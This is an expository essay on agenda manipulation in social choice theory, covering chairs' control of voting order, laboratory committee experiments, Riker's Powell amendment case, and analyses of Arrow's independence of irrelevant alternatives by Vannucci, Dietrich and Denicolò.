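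When the chair does have some power, though, simple majority may not be the best defence. Barberà and Gerber give an example with five voters. Two rank z, y, x, two rank y, x, z, and one ranks x, z, y. These are the alternatives that a chair can make win:

| Votes needed | Amendment | Successive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z | x, y, z |
| 3 | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| 4 | y, z | y, z |
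| 5 | x, y, z | x, y, z |

With a quota of three, y beats x by four to one, z beats y by three to two, and x beats z by three to two. Because of this cycle, the chair can make any of the three win. With a quota of four, only y's victory over x remains, and x can no longer win. With a quota of five, which means unanimity, no alternative can defeat a later one, so the chair puts the favourite last. Unanimity seems to protect every voter, but here it lets whoever sets the order decide the outcome. Barberà and Gerber prove that, for the amendment procedure, unanimity always gives the chair at least as many possible winners as any other quota.

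### Chairs who decide as they go

Banks assumed that the chair announces the whole order in advance. Ali and colleagues studied a chair who makes one proposal at a time after seeing the previous result, and who can't make binding promises about later proposals. In each of a fixed number of rounds, far-sighted voters choose between the new proposal and the current default, and the policy that survives the final round takes effect.

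Suppose the chair ranks the four policies a, b, c, d, the default is d, and there are three rounds. If the order is announced in advance, the chair can get b at best. But a chair who decides as they go can get policy a by proposing c, then b, then a.

With one round left, the chair can replace d with c, c with b, or b with a, because a majority supports each change. With two rounds left, the chair can get from d to b or from c to a. So in the first of the three rounds, keeping d would eventually lead to b, and accepting c would lead to a. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, so they vote for c.

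All three voters prefer the original policy d to the result. If voters 1 and 3 could promise each other to reject every proposal, they would keep d. But such a promise isn't credible, because voter 3 prefers c to d and would join voter 2 in accepting c if it came up in the last round.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair gets their favourite policy from every starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every other policy there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard model with three or more policy dimensions. It also holds whenever the chair can attach payments or local projects to a proposal, in which case three rounds are enough under simple majority.

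This result depends on a deadline. If the voters can keep reconsidering indefinitely, the chair has much less power, so a chair can gain by inventing a reason to stop.

Real legislatures also use agendas that fit neither of the two standard trees. Horan (2016), in *Agendas in Legislative Decision-Making*, describes a congressional procedure for a bill with two incompatible amendments. Members vote on the first amendment and, if it fails, on the second. They then choose between the resulting bill and the status quo. The first two votes follow the successive pattern, but the final vote can be between the status quo and any version of the bill, as in the amendment procedure. For a broad class of such mixtures, Horan shows that the results possible with far-sighted voters lie between the Banks set and the Smith set. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that earlier work underestimated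 the chair's influence over strategic voters because it considered only amendment agendas.

### Flying clubs and laboratory committees

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried to control a real decision through its agenda. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its fleet. As they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but the members still disagreed strongly. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine helped design an agenda that split the decision into a series of smaller questions, and the club chose the fleet the two men wanted.

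One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran laboratory committees. They controlled members' preferences by paying each member according to which option the committee chose, and then varied the agenda. Committees with the same preferences made different decisions under different agendas, largely as Plott and Levine had predicted.

Their predictions did not assume that people work out how every later vote would go. When a vote divides the options into two groups, some people choose the group that contains their favourite, some avoid the group that contains their least favourite, and others choose the group they like better on average.

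Whether voters pursue their favourite outcome or avoid their least favourite can matter as much as their preferences. Suppose the schools committee votes first on whether to give any aid, and then on which schools should get it. Voter 1 wants no aid and voter 2 wants aid, so voter 3, who ranks z first, x (no aid) second and y last, decides the first vote. If voter 3 votes for aid in pursuit of z, the committee then chooses y. If voter 3 votes against aid to avoid y, the outcome is x. A chair who wants to use this agenda therefore has to know which approach voter 3 takes, as well as voter 3's preferences.

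People seem to vote more strategically as they gain experience. Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt reported in 1989 that members of laboratory committees voted honestly at first and began to vote strategically only after repeated meetings with the same preferences. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a club that meets once to buy aircraft votes honestly, while strategic voting is a better assumption for an experienced parliamentary committee.

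Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, tested how committees vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in a way that favoured the early proposals, even when a chair had chosen the order for personal advantage. Other members did little to punish such chairs, partly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. The order of votes therefore had an effect that came from the obligation to return favours, which neither McKelvey's model nor Banks's includes.

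### Riker, Mackie and the Powell amendment

Experimenters can build a cycle into preferences in the laboratory, but it is much harder to establish whether real legislatures have cycles that a chair can exploit. Riker thought that they often have such cycles, and that the result of a majority vote therefore often reflects the agenda more than any "will of the people".

His best-known legislative case dates from 1956, when the US House of Representatives considered a bill to spend $1.6 billion on building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill.

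Riker believed the original bill would have passed, and he offered two explanations of what happened. In one, members voted honestly and their preferences formed a cycle in which the amended bill beat the original, the status quo beat the amended bill, and the original would have beaten the status quo. In the other, some opponents of the bill voted for the amendment to defeat the bill.

Riker told a similar story about Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York who opposed the direct election of senators. In 1902 Depew proposed that the plan for direct election include federal supervision of elections, which its southern supporters could not accept.

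The House never voted on the original school bill against the status quo, so the record can't confirm that there was a cycle. *The Powell Amendment*, a March 1956 article in Harvard's student newspaper, gives Riker some support, though it offers a journalist's impression rather than a count of votes. It says that the bill had "seemed destined for quick enactment" and that even critics of the government's programme accepted the proposal in principle.

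Farquharson's reasoning suggests a different explanation. The status quo came last in the order, and with far-sighted voters an alternative in last place wins only if it is the Condorcet winner. If a majority had preferred the original bill to no bill, it could have saved the bill by voting down the amendment. Members also had a public warning in February 1956, when The Charlotte News reported a letter to the president from eight House Democrats who expected the bill, if amended, to fail in the House or die in a Senate filibuster. So either a majority preferred the status quo, or some supporters of the bill voted for an amendment they had reason to think would kill it.

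Mackie (2009) challenges both of Riker's versions in *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*. As the chapter's title suggests, both versions imply that the bill's supporters acted against their own interests. Mackie also discusses a third version, which Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers published in 1990.

Riker answered the charge of irrationality in a 1985 article with Arthur Denzau and Kenneth Shepsle. They argued that legislators may foresee the consequences of a vote and still vote honestly, because they have to explain each vote to their constituents. A northern member who tried to save the bill by voting against Powell's amendment would have had to defend what looked like a vote for segregation. This makes the supporters' behaviour understandable, but it doesn't show that the original bill had a majority.

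Mackie claims more broadly in his book that nearly all published examples of harmful cycles are mistaken. Ingham (2013) replies that Mackie "greatly overstates" the case against Riker's premise, and finds no solid evidence that discussion among voters prevents cycles. Ingham still rejects Riker's conclusion. Riker wanted to limit the role of ordinary citizens, and Ingham thinks cycles are a greater problem for that kind of democracy than for one in which citizens decide policy themselves.

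The frequency of cycles probably depends on what the group is deciding. Delemazure cites evidence that most large elections have a Condorcet winner, which supports Mackie. But when selfish voters divide a fixed sum by majority rule, as in the £120,000 example, no division is a Condorcet winner, because some majority can always take more for itself. A chair who controls the order of votes may therefore have far more power over a budget than over a single issue.

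## Does independence of irrelevant alternatives prevent agenda manipulation?

A constitution can limit what a chair does with the agenda, but Arrow wanted a voting rule under which the agenda would not matter. His main argument for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the group ranking of two alternatives depends only on how each voter ranks those two, was that it would achieve this. Vannucci notes that it has since become almost commonplace to see IIA as a protection against manipulation. But Arrow's argument works only if voters rank nothing except what is on the agenda. Even then, IIA protects only the group's ranking of the available alternatives, and someone still has to choose those alternatives.

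### Arrow's argument

Arrow reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A group's choice from a set of alternatives should not depend on whether any others exist. Arrow borrowed this principle from the theory of individual choice.
2. If a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings, the group should cross that name off every list and apply its procedure to the names that remain.
3. Otherwise the result could depend on when the candidate happened to die.
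4. The choice from a set must therefore depend only on how the voters rank the members of that set. If two profiles contain the same rankings of those members, the group must make the same choice in both.

Step 4 is IIA in Arrow's original wording. Arrow showed what happens without it using the Borda count, which gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the four places on a ballot. Voters 1 and 2 rank x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks z, w, x, y. The first two rows of the table are Arrow's case, and the third extends it.

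| Alternatives on the ballot | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z and w | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| x, z and w | 7 | – | 7 | 4 |
| x and z | 5 | – | 4 | – |

With all four on the ballot, x wins. If y drops out, x and z tie. Arrow found this especially hard to accept because every voter prefers x to y. If w drops out too, x wins again. A chair who favours z would therefore remove y and keep w.

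### One profile or two

Arrow's example changes the alternatives while keeping the profile fixed, whereas IIA compares two profiles over the same alternatives. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, credits Charles Plott and Bengt Hansson with noticing this mismatch, and Paramesh Ray with distinguishing several conditions with similar names. Blin thinks "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name for Arrow's condition.

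Arrow makes this distinction in his paper. A few lines after the Borda example, he writes that IIA supposes a fixed set of alternatives. He relies on a different requirement, that the group always has a ranking, to keep choices consistent as the set varies.

A group can meet either demand without the other. Suppose it adopts voter 1's ranking when all four alternatives are on the agenda, and voter 3's ranking when y is missing. Both rules satisfy IIA, because each ranks any two alternatives by how a single voter ranks those two. Yet removing y changes the winner from x to z. Pairwise majority voting also satisfies IIA, but in the three-voter cycle a chair can determine the winner by choosing which pair to put to a vote.

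The Borda example can, however, easily be changed into a genuine violation of IIA. If y stays on the ballot and voters 1 and 2 move it to last place, where voter 3 already has it, the score goes from 10–8 to 10–10, even though nobody has changed their order of x and z. This is the same tie as Arrow's because, under the Borda count, putting y last on every ballot has the same effect as removing it.

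Blin also considers connecting the example with the condition by letting preferences depend on the menu. In a case from Luce and Raiffa, a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant prefers steak to spaghetti, but then learns that lobster is also available, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen, and now prefers spaghetti to steak. Changing the agenda can therefore change the profile. But IIA applies only when each voter's order of the two alternatives stays the same, so it would allow the group's order of steak and spaghetti to change along with the diner's.

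Blin defends IIA as a protection against lying, and argues that Condorcet wanted it for that reason, having seen how easily voters could manipulate Borda's method. This argument differs from Arrow's, and it is weak because the link it relies on between IIA and strategy-proofness holds only for dictatorships, as the earlier discussion of Satterthwaite's theorem showed.

### Two ways to count Borda points

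Arrow's complaint about the Borda count assumes that the club counts again after y drops out. The voters could instead rank every admissible alternative, and the club could add up the points once and choose the highest-scoring alternative available. Vannucci cites a 1977 article by the economist Amartya Sen for this contrast, which Sen also drew for versions of majority rule.

If the club counts once, from the full rankings, x stays ahead of z by 10 to 8 whether or not y is available. Removing a losing alternative then never changes the winner, because every choice comes from the same group ranking. The procedure still violates IIA, as the repaired example shows, because voters' opinions of y affect the order of x and z even when y is not on the agenda.

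If the club recounts for each agenda, its choice depends only on how the voters rank the alternatives on that agenda, which is the whole content of step 4 of Arrow's argument. But the choices no longer come from a single ranking. The club chooses x from x and z alone, so a single ranking would have to put x above z, yet the two tie when w is also available. With only two alternatives, the recount is majority voting, so it reproduces the three-voter cycle.

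With the Borda count, a club can therefore have one consistent ranking for all agendas or ignore what voters think of absent alternatives, but it cannot do both. Arrow's theorem extends this limit to every other rule that uses rankings, except dictatorships and rules that ignore unanimous preferences.

### The missing premise

Arrow's argument becomes valid if we state both demands. Let f be the rule that the group uses when all admissible alternatives are on the agenda, and h the rule that it uses for a smaller agenda B. Write R|B for a profile R with everything outside B crossed out, and f(R)|B for the part of the group ranking that concerns B. The rule h receives only R|B. Suppose also that the two rules always agree about the alternatives in B, so that f(R)|B = h(R|B) for every profile R. If two profiles R and R′ contain the same rankings of B, then

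f(R)|B = h(R|B) = h(R′|B) = f(R′)|B.

The group ranking of B is therefore the same in both profiles, which is IIA.

In the story of the dead candidate, the first demand, that h receive only the rankings of the survivors, comes from crossing out the name. The second, that the two rules agree, comes from the complaint about accidents of timing. So Ray and the other critics are right that the story does not illustrate IIA, but Arrow was right that IIA follows from the attitude behind the story.

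In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow added a reason for the first demand. He argued that a group could in principle observe its members' preferences among the available alternatives, but not their preferences among the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hansson's objection that this argument concerns one given set of available alternatives, whereas IIA applies to every subset. When all four alternatives are on the ballot, the group can observe voters' opinions of y as easily as any others, but IIA still forbids using them to order x and z.

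Gerry Mackie makes the same point using the American presidential election of 2000. Nobody thinks that the order of Gore and Bush should depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and Mackie sees no reason to call him irrelevant. Arrow can reply with the derivation above. If Nader had not run, the ballots would have contained no opinions about him, so a group that wants the same order of Gore and Bush in either case can't use those opinions when he does run. Someone who agrees with Mackie must either accept that Nader's withdrawal could reverse the order, or ask voters to rank him whether he runs or not.

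Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991 by deriving IIA from a condition on voting rules that they called regularity. Vannucci replies that regularity is hardly compelling unless voters rank only what is on the agenda. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz makes that assumption explicitly, arguing that collective choices can depend only on preferences that voting could reveal. In most elections, voters are asked only about the candidates who are standing, but a group is free to ask them about other options too.

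The group could also ask voters to grade each alternative on a common scale. It would then rank the alternatives by their median grades.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Voter 2 | Poor | Good | Acceptable |
| Voter 3 | Acceptable | Poor | Good |
| Median | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

These grades are consistent with the rankings in the three-voter cycle. The group ranks y first, with x and z tied behind it, and removing any one alternative does not change the medians of the other two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, median grading satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But this protection fails if voters adjust their grades to the agenda, as they might if they graded each alternative relative to the others. The grades must also mean much the same to everyone. If voters may have very different thresholds for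 "good", their grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again.

### Voters who rank everything

To test whether preventing agenda manipulation requires IIA, Vannucci adds the choice of agenda to the model. In the parallel version, each voter simultaneously submits a proposed agenda and a ranking of all the admissible alternatives. One rule combines the proposals into an agenda, and another combines the rankings into a group ranking. The group then uses only the part of its ranking that covers the alternatives on the agenda. Vannucci assumes that any subset of the admissible alternatives can become the agenda under some combination of proposals.

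The test for agenda manipulation compares how the group ranks the alternatives in an agenda C with how it ranks those same alternatives when the agenda is D, a larger set that contains all of C. The voters' own rankings stay fixed. A rule passes if every voter is indifferent between the two group rankings, where a voter judges each group ranking by how close it is to the voter's own.

Vannucci proves that every social welfare function passes the test (Proposition 1). The group computes its ranking f(R) from the voters' rankings alone, so it ranks the members of C by f(R)|C whichever agenda the proposals produce. No voter can therefore get a better ranking of C by changing the agenda.

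This proof relies on the procedure, in which voters rank all the alternatives before they know the agenda, and not on IIA. The Borda count passes the test if the group counts once from the full rankings, and so do a dictatorship and a rule that always ranks the alternatives alphabetically. Because every rule passes, the test can't help a group choose between them.

The procedure gives some protection against agenda manipulation. A chair cannot change the winner by removing a losing alternative, because the winner still tops the same ranking. Adding an admissible alternative can change the winner only if that alternative ranks at least as high as the current winner. This stops spoilers such as Charlotte in Tideman's school election from changing the result, provided the class has ranked Charlotte whether or not she is nominated.

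The term "agenda manipulation-proof" overstates what the definition rules out, because someone who controls which alternatives are available can still change the group's choice. In Arrow's profile the group ranking is x, z, y, w. If voter 3 can get x removed, the group chooses z, voter 3's favourite. The test does not detect this because it compares only the order of the remaining alternatives, which has not changed. Vannucci concedes that agenda manipulation in this sense is still possible under any transitive ranking.

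Every voting rule shares this weakness of the parallel model, since none can choose an alternative that isn't on the agenda. Dictatorship satisfies IIA, for example, but the decision still changes if someone removes the dictator's favourite. Keeping alternatives available requires rules about who may remove them.

Arrow's example can also recur when the admissible set is chosen. If whoever settles that set leaves out y, nobody ranks y, the Borda count starts with three alternatives, and x and z tie. Vannucci assigns the admissible set to a separate procedure, so the model doesn't cover this kind of interference. In practice, a chair who can no longer gain by deleting y from the agenda has a new reason to keep it out of the admissible set.

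The procedure also burdens voters by making them rank every admissible alternative, including those not on the agenda. With ten admissible alternatives and an agenda of three, a full ranking settles 45 pairwise comparisons when three would be enough. Vannucci accepts this redundancy to get a group ranking that does not depend on the agenda. He adds that collecting the full rankings before choosing the agenda, instead of at the same time, would give essentially the same procedure. But the order could matter to a manipulator, because someone who has seen the group ranking knows exactly which alternatives to remove.

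### Voters who rank only the agenda

In Vannucci's sequential model, the voters first settle the agenda and then rank only the alternatives on it, so the group needs a separate ranking rule for each possible agenda. The test is the same as before, except that the two group rankings now come from different rules. One rule takes the voters' rankings of C. The other takes their rankings of the larger agenda D, and the test uses only how its result ranks the alternatives in C. Every voter must be indifferent between the two rankings of C.

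Proposition 2 shows that every social welfare function that satisfies IIA passes this test, and that every function that passes satisfies a weaker form of IIA. The weaker form applies only to "projective" profiles, those in which the group ranking matches some voter's ranking.

The weaker condition is much weaker than full IIA. Vannucci's example is a rule that uses the Borda ranking unless it matches some voter's ranking, in which case the group copies one designated voter. In every projective profile, the group's ranking is the designated voter's, so the weaker condition holds. Arrow's profile shows that full IIA fails. The Borda ranking there is x, z, y, w. If voters 1 and 2 move y to last place, x and z tie. In both cases the Borda ranking matches nobody's ballot, so the group adopts it. The group therefore stops ranking x above z, although no voter has changed how they rank x against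 z.

Vannucci then asks, in Remark 3, whether a rule that passes the sequential test must satisfy IIA in full, and offers a counterexample. Here is a version with three voters. If voter 2 or voter 3 ranks z above w, the group ranking is x, y, z, w. Otherwise the group copies voter 1. Consider these two profiles:

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | y, x, w, z | y, x, w, z |
| Voter 2 | x, y, w, z | x, y, z, w |
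| Voter 3 | x, y, w, z | x, y, w, z |
| Group | y, x, w, z | x, y, z, w |

The group's order of x and y reverses between the two profiles although no voter's order of them changes, so the rule violates IIA. Both profiles are projective, because the group agrees with voter 1 in one and with voter 2 in the other. The rule therefore violates the weaker condition too. If it also passed the sequential test, as stated in Remark 3, the second half of Proposition 2 would be false.

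The mistake seems to be in the remark. Vannucci checks that the rule passes by taking the group ranking of all the alternatives and crossing out those not in C, once directly and once after first narrowing the ranking to D. This is the parallel test, in which voters have ranked every alternative, and the two results are the same for any rule.

In the sequential model, the group has to rank x and y from ballots that list only x and y. Those ballots are identical in the two profiles, so the rule for the smaller agenda must produce the same ranking in both. If it puts y above x, the result differs from the full ranking in profile 2, and voters 2 and 3 are not indifferent. If it puts x above y, the result differs from the full ranking in profile 1, and voter 1 is not indifferent. A tie differs from the full ranking in both profiles. The rule therefore fails the sequential test, so Proposition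 2 still holds.

The example also raises the more basic question of what it means to restrict a rule to a smaller agenda. Vannucci defines the sequential test for a single social welfare function using the function's restriction to each agenda. But the rule in the example has no restriction to the agenda of x and y, because applying it requires the voters' order of z and w, which nobody has asked for. In general, a rule can be restricted to an agenda B only if the group's ranking of B depends only on the voters' rankings of B, which is IIA. In proving the first half of Proposition 2, Vannucci writes that the restricted rule is well defined "precisely because" the original satisfies IIA.

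On a strict reading, then, the sequential test applies only to rules that satisfy IIA, and all of them pass, which would make the test equivalent to IIA. Vannucci used the word "equivalent" in an earlier version of the article, *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and the Worth of Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (May 2022), and softened it to "tightly related" in the later one.

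A looser reading lets the group choose any rule for each smaller agenda, but this gives it little extra freedom. The group can rank two alternatives, x and y, in three ways: x first, y first or a tie. A voter who prefers x to y would most like x to be first, then a tie, then y first, so that voter is indifferent between two results only if they are identical. The rule for the pair must therefore rank x and y exactly as the rule for the full set does whenever at least one voter has a strict preference between them, and the earlier derivation then gives IIA for that pair. The only exception is when every voter is indifferent between x and y.

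Vannucci leaves open whether any interesting rules could pass the sequential test while satisfying only the weaker condition. If this argument is right, almost certainly none could. When voters' rankings contain no ties, the exception never arises and the test requires full IIA.

### What IIA costs

By Arrow's theorem, a social welfare function satisfying IIA and weak Pareto must be a dictatorship. The economist Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that giving up weak Pareto to keep IIA gains almost nothing.

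Besides IIA, Wilson's theorem assumes only a very mild condition that Vannucci calls weak sovereignty: for any alternatives x and y, there is some profile in which the group ranks x at least as high as y. With three or more alternatives, only three kinds of rule satisfy both conditions. One is dictatorship. Another is inverse dictatorship, in which the group strictly prefers y to x whenever a particular person strictly prefers x to y. The last is the global stalemate, in which the group is indifferent between all the alternatives whatever the voters prefer.

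Dropping weak sovereignty as well allows rules that combine different ways of ranking alternatives. A constitution could always place x and y above z and w, let voter 1 decide the order of x and y, and let voter 2 decide the order of z and w. This rule satisfies IIA and has no dictator over the whole ranking, but z can never rank above x, even if every voter prefers it. Wilson showed that every rule satisfying IIA is made up of parts like these. In each part, the constitution fixes the order, the order follows or reverses one person's preferences, or the group is always indifferent.

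Hansson had already proved in 1969 that the global stalemate is the only social welfare function that satisfies IIA and treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. The proof is short for three voters. Under these conditions, the group's order of two alternatives depends only on how many voters prefer each. Every contest in the three-voter cycle is a two-to-one split. If such a split favoured either side, the group would have a cycle instead of a ranking, so a two-to-one split must produce a tie.

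Now suppose that voters 1 and 2 rank z below both x and y, voter 3 ranks z above both, and each voter may have any preference between x and y. Then z ties with x and with y, since both splits are two to one. Because the group ranking is transitive, x and y tie as well. By IIA, they still tie wherever the voters place z. The group is therefore indifferent between x and y even when all three voters strictly prefer x. Vannucci calls a tie despite a unanimous strict preference a stalemate.

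Vannucci's Proposition 4 reaches the same rule from weaker conditions than equal treatment. It keeps weak sovereignty and adds that power must not belong to one person alone. If a single voter can guarantee that the group ranks some x at least as high as some y, then some set of voters that excludes this person must be able to do the same for some pair of alternatives. Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships fail this condition, so by Wilson's theorem only the global stalemate is left. No rule is left if every ranking must also be possible as a group ranking, or if the group must adopt any ranking that all its members share.

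The global stalemate is immune to the kind of agenda manipulation Vannucci tests for, because it ranks all the alternatives on every agenda as tied. But it also leaves every decision to whoever breaks the ties.

Relaxing the demand for a transitive group ranking does not help much either. If only the group's strict preferences must be transitive, and not its indifference, its choices are still path independent, so the order of votes makes no difference. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports Gibbard's result that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, the group strictly prefers x to y whenever everyone in some fixed set of people does, and any member of that set can prevent the group from strictly preferring an alternative that the member likes less.

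In 1983, John Ferejohn and Richard McKelvey replaced the ranking with a looser standard of stability, the von Neumann–Morgenstern solution. This is a set of alternatives in which none beats another, and every alternative outside the set loses to at least one inside it. According to Vannucci's summary of their theorem, a group that requires a slightly stronger form of IIA must either give someone an unlimited veto or be open to manipulation through the order of votes.

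### Judgments instead of preferences

The same problem arises when a group has to agree on facts. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) imagines a central bank whose board decides by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree.

| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
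| Will the economy grow? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will prices rise? | Yes | No | No | No |

The chair takes the last question off the agenda and puts the other two to a vote. The board answers yes to both, and these answers together imply that prices will rise. In the earlier court example, the same pattern of opinions made the verdict depend on whether the judges voted on the reasons or the result.

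Dietrich gives the group a separate rule for each agenda it might face, as in Vannucci's sequential model. The family of rules is agenda-insensitive if, with the members' own judgments fixed, any two agendas lead to the same group judgment on every proposition they share. Dietrich proves that a family is agenda-insensitive exactly when its rules have two properties, provided that any single question can form an agenda by itself.

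One property is independence, the counterpart of IIA. Under independence, the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition. As in the derivation of IIA, if a proposition is alone on the agenda, the group can use only the members' judgments on it, and every larger agenda must lead to the same answer.

The other property is coherence. When someone adds propositions to the agenda, there must be at least one way for the members to judge the additions that leaves the group's earlier conclusions unchanged. Independence alone does not ensure this, as shown by the group that copied voter 1 when y was on the agenda and voter 3 when it was not. Dietrich's theorem makes explicit what Arrow left out, that a condition on each rule must be combined with a condition on how the rules for different agendas fit together.

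A preference ranking is a special case in which the propositions have the form "x is better than y". Dietrich allows no ties, which rules out the global stalemate. With three or more alternatives, agenda-insensitivity implies dictatorship if the group must also adopt any ranking that all members share. This derives Arrow's theorem from a direct requirement about agendas.

The bank's three questions have a looser logical structure, and a rule without a dictator exists for them. The board could require unanimity to conclude that the economy will grow, that prices won't rise, or that growth would not raise prices, and otherwise conclude the opposite in each case. In the example, it would conclude that the economy won't grow, that prices will rise, and that growth would raise them. These answers are consistent, and each stays the same whichever other questions are on the agenda.

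The board's answers also imply that prices will rise without growth, a combination that every member rejects. If the chair asked about this combination directly, the members would all say no, and a board that respects unanimity would have to reverse itself. Dietrich shows that if no change of agenda may reverse a judgment that all members share, even one that is only implicit in their answers, then agenda-insensitivity requires a dictator for almost every agenda. If no change of agenda may reverse any implicit judgment, every agenda with more than one question requires either a dictator or a group whose answers never change.

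The result about shared judgments does not hold for agendas with at most two questions or for agendas whose questions form a scale. For instance, the board might ask separately whether prices will rise by at most 1, 2 and 3 per cent. If its members expect rises of 1, 2 and 4 per cent, the majority answers are no, yes and yes. These match the answers of the median member, who expects 2 per cent, and adding or removing a threshold does not change the majority answers for the other thresholds.

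## Independence conditions for a fixed agenda

Arrow wanted IIA because agendas change. Suppose instead that the law gives the schools committee the same three policies every year, and nobody may add or drop one. The committee then never has to fall back on a second choice, so it doesn't need a group ranking. It needs only a social choice correspondence, a rule that picks one or more winners from the fixed agenda for every profile. Denicolò (1989), in *Fixed Agenda Social Choice Theory*, describes Arrow's theorem as being about a larger task, choosing from every possible subset of the alternatives. But the smaller task doesn't escape the theorem if the group still insists on independence.

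### Independence with one agenda

Bengt Hansson pioneered the study of fixed agendas in 1969. Independence, in the form that Vincenzo Denicolò gave it, compares two profiles:

If x wins and y loses in one profile, and every voter keeps the same ordering of x and y in another profile, then y loses there too.

The condition does not require x to win in the second profile, because a third alternative may defeat both.

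Arrow's framework gives one reason to want this condition. Suppose the winners are the top alternatives in a group ranking that satisfies IIA. If x wins and y loses, the group ranks x above y. By IIA, it also ranks x above y in any other profile where every voter orders the two as before, so y can't win there either. Denicolò (2000), in *Independence of irrelevant alternatives and consistency of choice*, presents Hansson's condition as the link between IIA and the consistency of a group's choices. On that account, the condition was meant to explain Arrow's theorem, not to prevent either kind of manipulation.

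Misreporting gives another reason for the condition. If ballots contain no ties, every strategy-proof rule that always picks a single winner satisfies it. Suppose such a rule picked x in one profile and y in another, although every voter ordered x and y the same way in both. Now suppose we move x and y into the top two places on every ballot in both profiles, keeping their order. Under a strategy-proof rule, a winner still wins if no voter moves another alternative from below it to above it, so x still wins in the first profile and y in the second. But the two profiles now differ only below the top two places, so by the same property x must also win in the second, which contradicts y being the single winner there.

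An example with two voters is enough to show how demanding independence is. Under the Pareto rule, an alternative loses only if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x, z, y | z, x, y |
| Voter 2 | y, x, z | y, z, x |
| Winners under the Pareto rule | x and y | y and z |

In profile 1, y wins and z loses, the latter because both voters prefer x to z. Neither voter changes the order of y and z in profile 2, so independence requires z to lose there as well. The Pareto rule violates independence because it lets z win in profile 2.

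If a committee treats the voters evenly in profile 1, independence requires it to reject z in profile 2. The committee must also reject x, because both voters prefer z to x. That leaves only y, which is voter 2's favourite and voter 1's last choice.

### The impossibility theorem

Denicolò proved in 1985 that, with at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, any social choice correspondence that satisfies independence and weak Pareto has a dictator. Weak Pareto here means that an alternative loses if everyone strictly prefers some other one. A dictator is a voter whose strict preference for x over y always makes y lose.

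Duddy and Piggins (2020), in *A foundation for Pareto optimality*, give a short proof that can be condensed into four steps. A group of voters is decisive for x over y if y loses whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y. In the profiles below, every voter ranks any other alternatives below x, y and z, so weak Pareto eliminates them.

1. A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for x over y. Let its members rank x, y, z, and let everyone else put y above z. Then z loses because everyone prefers y, and y loses because the group prefers x, so x wins alone. The other voters may put x and z in either order. By independence, z therefore loses whenever the group's members prefer x to z. Similar moves reach every other pair.

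2. Take the smallest decisive group, G. There must be one, since weak Pareto makes the set of all voters decisive. If G has one member, that voter is the dictator, so suppose it has more.

3. Every member of G has a veto: y can't win alone if some member prefers x to y. Suppose it did. Some members of G must not share that preference, or G would have defeated y. Call them the dissenters. Without changing anyone's order of x and y, let the dissenters put z above both, and let the rest of G put z above y. Now y loses because all of G prefers z. By independence, x still loses, as it did when y won. So z wins alone. Only the dissenters had to put z above x, so they are decisive for z over x and, by step 1, for every pair. But G was supposed to be the smallest decisive group.

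4. Split G into two parts. Give one part voter 1's rankings from the table and the other part voter 2's, while everyone outside G keeps the same ranking throughout. In profile 1, z loses because all of G prefers x. The vetoes prevent x or y from winning alone, so both win. In profile 2, z still loses by independence, and x loses because all of G prefers z. That leaves y as the only winner, but the members with voter 1's rankings prefer x to y and can veto this. The contradiction shows that G has only one member.

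The proof never removes an alternative or changes the order of votes. A constitution that fixes the agenda therefore stops agenda manipulation without making Arrow's condition any less restrictive. The theorem also implies Arrow's result. If a ranking rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, then the choice rule that selects its top-ranked alternatives has a dictator. When x and y take the top two places on every ballot and the dictator prefers x, x wins alone, so the group ranks x above y. IIA extends this to every profile with the same individual rankings of x and y.

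Vannucci uses Hansson's work to address a case between the two models of agenda formation, in which a group collects full rankings first, settles the agenda afterwards, and picks winners without forming a group ranking. A suitably extended version of IIA still leads to dictatorship in this case.

Duddy and Piggins use the idea of blocking to compare weaker versions of independence. A winner x blocks y if y loses in every profile where each voter ranks x and y as in the current profile.

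| Condition | Which winners must block a losing alternative? | Result when combined with weak Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Every winner | A dictator |
| P-independence | At least one winner | A group in which each member can make their sole favourite a winner |
| Weak independence | The winner, if there is only one | A group in which each member has a veto |

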